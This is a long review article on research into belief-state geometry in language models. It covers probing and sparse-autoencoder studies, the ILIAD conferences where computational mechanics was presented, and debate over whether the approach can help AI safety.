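In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues, including Riechers and Shai, looked for the beliefs in actual language models. They prompted six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, with 20,000 letters (such as "F Q V F") generated by each of 40 HMMs, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From letter 15,000 on, a linear fit recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM.

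Those scores overstate the evidence, because for three of the four families of HMMs, the fit also scored surprisingly well when the letters had no long-range structure. With thousands of dimensions, it is easy to read recent letters off the activations. Comparing the activations with the correct next-token probabilities is more informative. For two families, the activations predicted the beliefs better than those probabilities could. Across most HMMs, the size of this advantage closely followed what the theory allows. The advantage vanished for Mess3, as expected, because there the next-token probabilities determine the belief.

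Replacing the belief at the last ten positions in the final third of the layers moved the model's prediction towards the one the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the information beyond the next token affects later predictions. They also chose HMMs that the models predicted well, and the models were reading artificial letter sequences. Still, the result is the best evidence so far that the 2024 finding extends to large models.

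### Searching in ordinary text

Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary text, so there is nothing to fit. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched directly for triangles and tetrahedra in layer 20 of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. Levinson is an independent researcher, but Simplex supported the project with a scholarship and computing resources.

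A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Many latents correspond to something a person can recognize. Levinson's dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which about 68 are active on a typical token. Levinson grouped latents whose directions lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace. For each group, Levinson then used another network to describe the activations as mixtures of a few extreme points, which would be the corners if the activations formed a simplex. Thirteen groups looked like a simplex with at least three corners. As a control, Levinson divided the latents into random groups of the same sizes, and three of those passed the same screening.

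The activations of a group of latents can form a triangle without encoding a belief, for example if three latents each respond to a different kind of context. The position inside the triangle would then add no information about the next token beyond what the best single latent provides. Levinson therefore compared how well the position and the best single latent predicted the model's probabilities for 50 tokens. The position was clearly the better predictor in 5 of the 13 groups, three of them either near the corners or in the interior and two in both regions. It was not the better predictor in any of the three random groups.

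Levinson treats this contrast as the central result, but three controls are very few. If random groups passed as often as real ones, there would be a 29% chance that all five passes fell among the thirteen real groups. The test is also easy to pass for the wrong reason, because a position in a triangle combines information from several latents, and that alone can make it outperform any single one. Levinson raises this possibility for the group with the strongest result, which has 26 latents and no clear meaning.

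The second test was to push the activations towards a corner and see whether the model's text changed accordingly. One language model had labelled the corners, and another judged the results. Only one of the five groups that passed the first test had labels clear enough to try. It seems to concern grammatical person, and it scored 0.419, the highest of all, against 0.150 to 0.358 for the random groups. But the judge could not recognize the second-person corner even in unaltered text, and the position's advantage disappeared in the interior of the triangle. That leaves mostly a contrast between first and third person, and an ordinary linear feature can represent a line between two points. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says confirming them would require text whose hidden variable is known.

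In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) generated text with a hidden variable planted in it, apparently without Simplex's involvement. While Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary prose, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. Each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A transformer with 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on 400,000 of these documents, had to infer the active direction from the words.

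A linear fit recovered the correct belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 in a control network trained on text where the direction jumped to any of the other seven. The control network could recognize the directions but had not been trained on the ring, so only the difference of 0.08 reflects knowledge of how the hidden variable moves. Before the first change in a document, when this knowledge doesn't help, the fit scored the same in both networks.

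Jerpelea also tested whether the eight directions form a ring in the activations. The apparent ring came largely from traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour of the current one. After removing these traces, Jerpelea found a fainter ring that accounted for 38% of the variation between the eight average activations. The true order of the directions fitted a circle better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, but it did not stand out in the control networks. Jerpelea ran no interventions, so it is unknown whether the network uses the ring.

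## What was presented at ILIAD and how it was received

Papers and forum posts document this research in detail, but there is much less public information about the conferences themselves. Announcements show what the organisers planned, and a few later pages confirm that particular events took place. Most published reactions come from online discussions, some from before the first conference, so they don't show what an ILIAD audience thought.

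### ILIAD 2024

On 5 June 2024 ILIAD announced its first conference, to run from 28 August to 3 September at Lighthaven in Berkeley. Tickets were free, and much of the programme was to be an "unconference", in which participants propose and lead their own sessions. The organisers also planned five workshop tracks. Riechers was to lead the track on computational mechanics, and Jesse Hoogland the one on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. Daniel Hermann's track was on agent foundations, the study of how agents reason, cooperate and form desires. Tom Everitt's was on using causal models to understand agents' incentives, and John Wentworth's was on how it all fits together.

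Eleven speakers had confirmed by then, including Shai, Riechers, Crutchfield and Fernando Rosas, who later co-authored the work on factored representations. About 120 people attended, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (ILIAD, 2025).

The best-documented session on computational mechanics is Crutchfield's talk on 30 August. His own centre, the Complexity Sciences Center at the University of California, Davis, lists it in its *Selected Talks* as "History and Future of Computational Mechanics: From Energy to Information and Back Again". The centre's *Meetings* page includes it among the selected recordings, so the talk evidently took place. It is unclear from the title whether he discussed neural networks. For Riechers's track, the announcement shows only that the organisers planned it and that he was to lead it.

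### ODYSSEY and AENEID

The second conference, ODYSSEY, ran from 25 to 29 August 2025, again at Lighthaven. *Announcing ILIAD2: ODYSSEY* (ILIAD, 2025) lists Crutchfield and Shai among the confirmed attendees and computational mechanics among the topics. A later copy of the official conference page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, lists Shai and Riechers as confirmed attendees but not Crutchfield.

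Neither list shows who gave a talk. At an unconference, someone on either list could have led several sessions or none. Crutchfield's own list of talks includes none at ODYSSEY, but it is only a selection.

ILIAD's *Announcing*, from April 2026, gives the plan for the third conference, AENEID, which was to host 150 to 200 attendees on 3–7 August. Computational mechanics was again one of the topics. By then Iliad had become an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, with taught courses and a research fellowship as well as the conference. It scheduled a three-week course to start right after AENEID. Because the announcement describes only plans, it doesn't establish which sessions on computational mechanics took place.

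All three conference announcements link to the 2024 post by Shai and colleagues. On the ODYSSEY page, the link text is "Computational Mechanics", so anyone who followed it would have been introduced to the subject as Simplex's work on transformers, with four decades of physics as background.

### The Proceedings

ILIAD also started a journal for conference papers. The first issue, with nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference, came out in April 2025, more than eight months after the event. The editors acknowledged that they had assigned reviews at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise, and said that turnaround should take no more than two months. They were still satisfied with the papers' overall quality and opened submissions for a second issue. They did not list the nine papers' titles in their announcement, so it is unclear whether any concerned computational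 mechanics.

The ODYSSEY organisers promised featured-talk invitations for provisionally accepted papers. An accepted paper on computational mechanics would therefore be decent evidence that a talk was planned, but it would not show that the talk took place.

When a reader asked about the journal's scope, the editors replied that they generally wanted to avoid subjects that good existing journals already cover, such as "almost all interpretability". Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and it includes most of Simplex's work. This may partly explain why Simplex's papers appeared at NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine learning conference. It can't fully explain it, because Shai and colleagues had a manuscript online by 24 May 2024, before the organisers had announced the first conference. The Proceedings also accept work that has already appeared elsewhere,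 so publishing at NeurIPS would not have ruled out a submission. Large machine learning conferences are also an obvious place to present experiments on transformers.

### An organiser among the authors

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who announced the 2024 conference with Nora Ammann, is also a co-author of the paper by Shai and colleagues. In the interview with Filan, Riechers recalled an unexpected message from him saying that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers replied that he knew the field and Gietelink Oldenziel did not. He thought the theory was about dynamics, while neural networks, as far as he understood them, simply passed information forward. Gietelink Oldenziel persisted until Riechers accepted that a transformer's state does evolve as it moves through the context.

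Shai had met him separately, at an event for rationalists that Shai had not been invited to. Shai was then a neuroscientist training rats, and had spent years telling lab colleagues about computational mechanics without finding a use for it. After a bad day with the rats, Shai wrote to Sarah Marzen, and the four of them eventually began working on neural networks together.

Ammann was also connected to the research. Riechers named her among those who had offered to help, along with PIBBSS, the programme that supported Shai during the early work. Because the people who announced ILIAD already had ties to the project, a track there is weak evidence of independent approval. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Acceptance at NeurIPS and ICML is stronger evidence, since those conferences choose their reviewers without reference to ILIAD.

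### Looking for fractals in reverse

The most substantial early response was *Why Would Belief-States Have A Fractal Structure* by Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), published the day after Shai's post. Wentworth, who would lead an ILIAD track four months later, had at first misunderstood the result but changed his mind after an exchange with Shai.

They compared the Mess3 fractal to a "chaos game", which draws a fractal by repeatedly moving a point, choosing a rule at random for each move. In Mess3, the rules are the three belief updates, and each new token determines which one applies.

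On this view, the fractal is a property of the beliefs themselves, and the network only has to represent those beliefs linearly. Wentworth and Lorell did not find the linear representation very surprising. But months later, Shai and Riechers both told Filan that they had no good explanation for why the representation is linear, and Riechers called it almost too good to be true.

Wentworth and Lorell were excited by the prospect of running the experiment backwards. Shai and colleagues had started with known hidden states and looked for the matching shape. The reverse would be to take a network trained on real data, search its activations for sets made of smaller copies of themselves, and work out from how the copies fit together how the network updates its beliefs. That might reveal what the hidden variables are. Wentworth and Lorell think the hard part of interpretability is finding out what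 a network's internal signals represent in the outside world, and they saw this as at least a way to begin.

They also thought the gap between theory and practice "looks substantial". The fractal was noisy even in a toy network, and a real one would have far more dimensions and structure. Riechers explained to Filan that a fractal is expected only when the smallest generator leaves an observer unsure which state the source has moved to, even if the observer knew its previous state and saw the token. Random-Random-XOR has no such ambiguity, so a search for self-similar shapes would miss it. Levinson later looked for triangles and tetrahedra instead.

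One reader of the post asked whether a network short of space would track full distributions when it could store something smaller, such as the most likely value and a spread. The guess in reply was that networks would exploit independence between parts of the world, which is what Shai and colleagues found in toy transformers two years later. Another commenter predicted the same shortcut for independent sources, then pointed to a harder case. Text is a person's record of the world, so the world's process passes through the writer's, and the two are not independent. The experiments with independent sources don't show how a network represents that combination, which bears directly on whether it has learned about the world or only about people's writing.

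Shai thanked them for the proposal, called it great, and said his own views on how the work could help safety were still evolving.

### The case for safety

In the interview, published four weeks after ILIAD 2024, Shai and Riechers gave a fuller answer. Riechers began with decision-making, saying that people argue about the probability of an AI catastrophe without a clear idea of which outcomes they are assigning probabilities to. He said better understanding could suggest new ways to intervene, or could show that things will go badly regardless, which would also be worth knowing.

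Much of that supports understanding neural networks by any method. Shai's examples were more specific to computational mechanics. Researchers have no known correct answers against which to check the features that sparse autoencoders find. A transformer trained on a known HMM could provide them, because the correct beliefs can be calculated. Shai also wanted a better definition of a capability, so that a test of what a model can do would correspond to something identifiable inside the model.

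The most ambitious hope is to predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. Shai described a possible experiment in which a transformer is trained on two sources with the same hidden structure, one emitting As and Bs and the other Xs and Ys. The network could learn to predict both perfectly without learning that they share a structure. To test this, researchers would give it sequences that mix the two alphabets, which it never saw in training, while the hidden structure stays the same. If it still predicted as well as possible, it would have learned the shared structure. The theory would also predict that the two belief-state geometries in the activations should line up in a network that has learned this structure, and may lie in separate subspaces in one that hasn't.

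Simplex later extended the idea that a model infers the source of its prompt, treating the personas a language model can adopt as sources. On this view, the tone of a prompt shifts the model's beliefs about which persona is writing. This is an attractive way to think about changes in a model's character, but the experiments behind it used coins and other toy sources.

Riechers considered the theory's independence from any one architecture a particular strength, since it would remain useful if something replaced the transformer. In its July 2025 progress report, however, Simplex attributed behaviour on familiar data largely to the training data, but expected behaviour on unfamiliar data to depend on the architecture as well. Safety researchers most need predictions for unfamiliar situations, where the general theory will not be enough by itself.

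### Doubts about the case

Filan raised the most basic objection, which is that the theory describes an observer predicting another process, whereas the worry about AI is that it acts and changes the world. Riechers answered that computational mechanics also covers devices that take inputs and produce outputs. The smallest model of such a device is called an epsilon-transducer, the counterpart to the epsilon-machine. He called the existing work preliminary and said that he and Shai had no capacity to pursue it at the time. Ehrlich and colleagues have since studied agents that react to each other, but only in small artificial systems.

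In a forum thread under *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time*, one participant hoped to recover HMMs from parts of a real model, and complained that academics had put far less effort into noisy real-world data than into theory. Another participant, who was sympathetic to the field, suspected that building an exact epsilon-machine or mixed-state presentation is computationally intractable in realistic cases, but knew of no proof. Any workable approximation would probably have to exploit the special structure of real data. The second participant also expected the theory to have its largest impact through transducers, as a tool for agent foundations.

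That thread also shows why people in agent foundations might care. They want theorems about what a successful agent must contain, but many existing results show only that it behaves as if it contained something. One commenter offered computational mechanics as a solution, arguing that an agent rewarded for prediction must contain the mixed-state presentation if it predicts optimally. This claim is too strong for transformers, because they can look back at earlier tokens.

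In his later review of the original post, Shai called the research programme "in a real sense a bet" that could fail to be useful at scale. Simplex had about ten people by then, some of them assigned to attack the theory and its experiments. He also regretted that the organisation had published so little of what it had learned, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how the programme is going.

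### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory had its own track at ILIAD 2024, and Filan asked how it compares with computational mechanics. The theory comes from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and concerns the loss landscape, which is like a map where each place is a possible setting of a network's weights and the altitude is the network's error. Many settings can do the same job, so the low ground stays flat in some directions. The theory relates the shape of this low ground to what an ideal Bayesian learner would learn.

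Riechers said that singular learning theory studies how a particular model with particular adjustable weights learns, while computational mechanics studies what good prediction requires of any model. Shai saw singular learning theory as mainly about the learning process and computational mechanics as mainly about inference, meaning what a network does with the tokens it reads once its weights are fixed. Filan suggested that this makes them something like duals, and Riechers thought they could be complementary.

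Only the computational mechanics side made this comparison, and Shai said he was no expert on singular learning theory. But he admired Timaeus, a research group that works on it, and Gietelink Oldenziel was affiliated with Timaeus when the 2024 paper appeared. One possible connection between the theories is the gradual sharpening of the Mess3 fractal during training. Shai had already listed this as a next step in April 2024, asking whether the fractal's development could be related to phenomena in singular learning theory.

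Singular learning theory and computational mechanics both idealise the network. Singular learning theory is about Bayesian learning, and Riechers admitted to some confusion when people apply it to networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. Computational mechanics has a similar problem, because it describes perfect predictors and real networks predict imperfectly.
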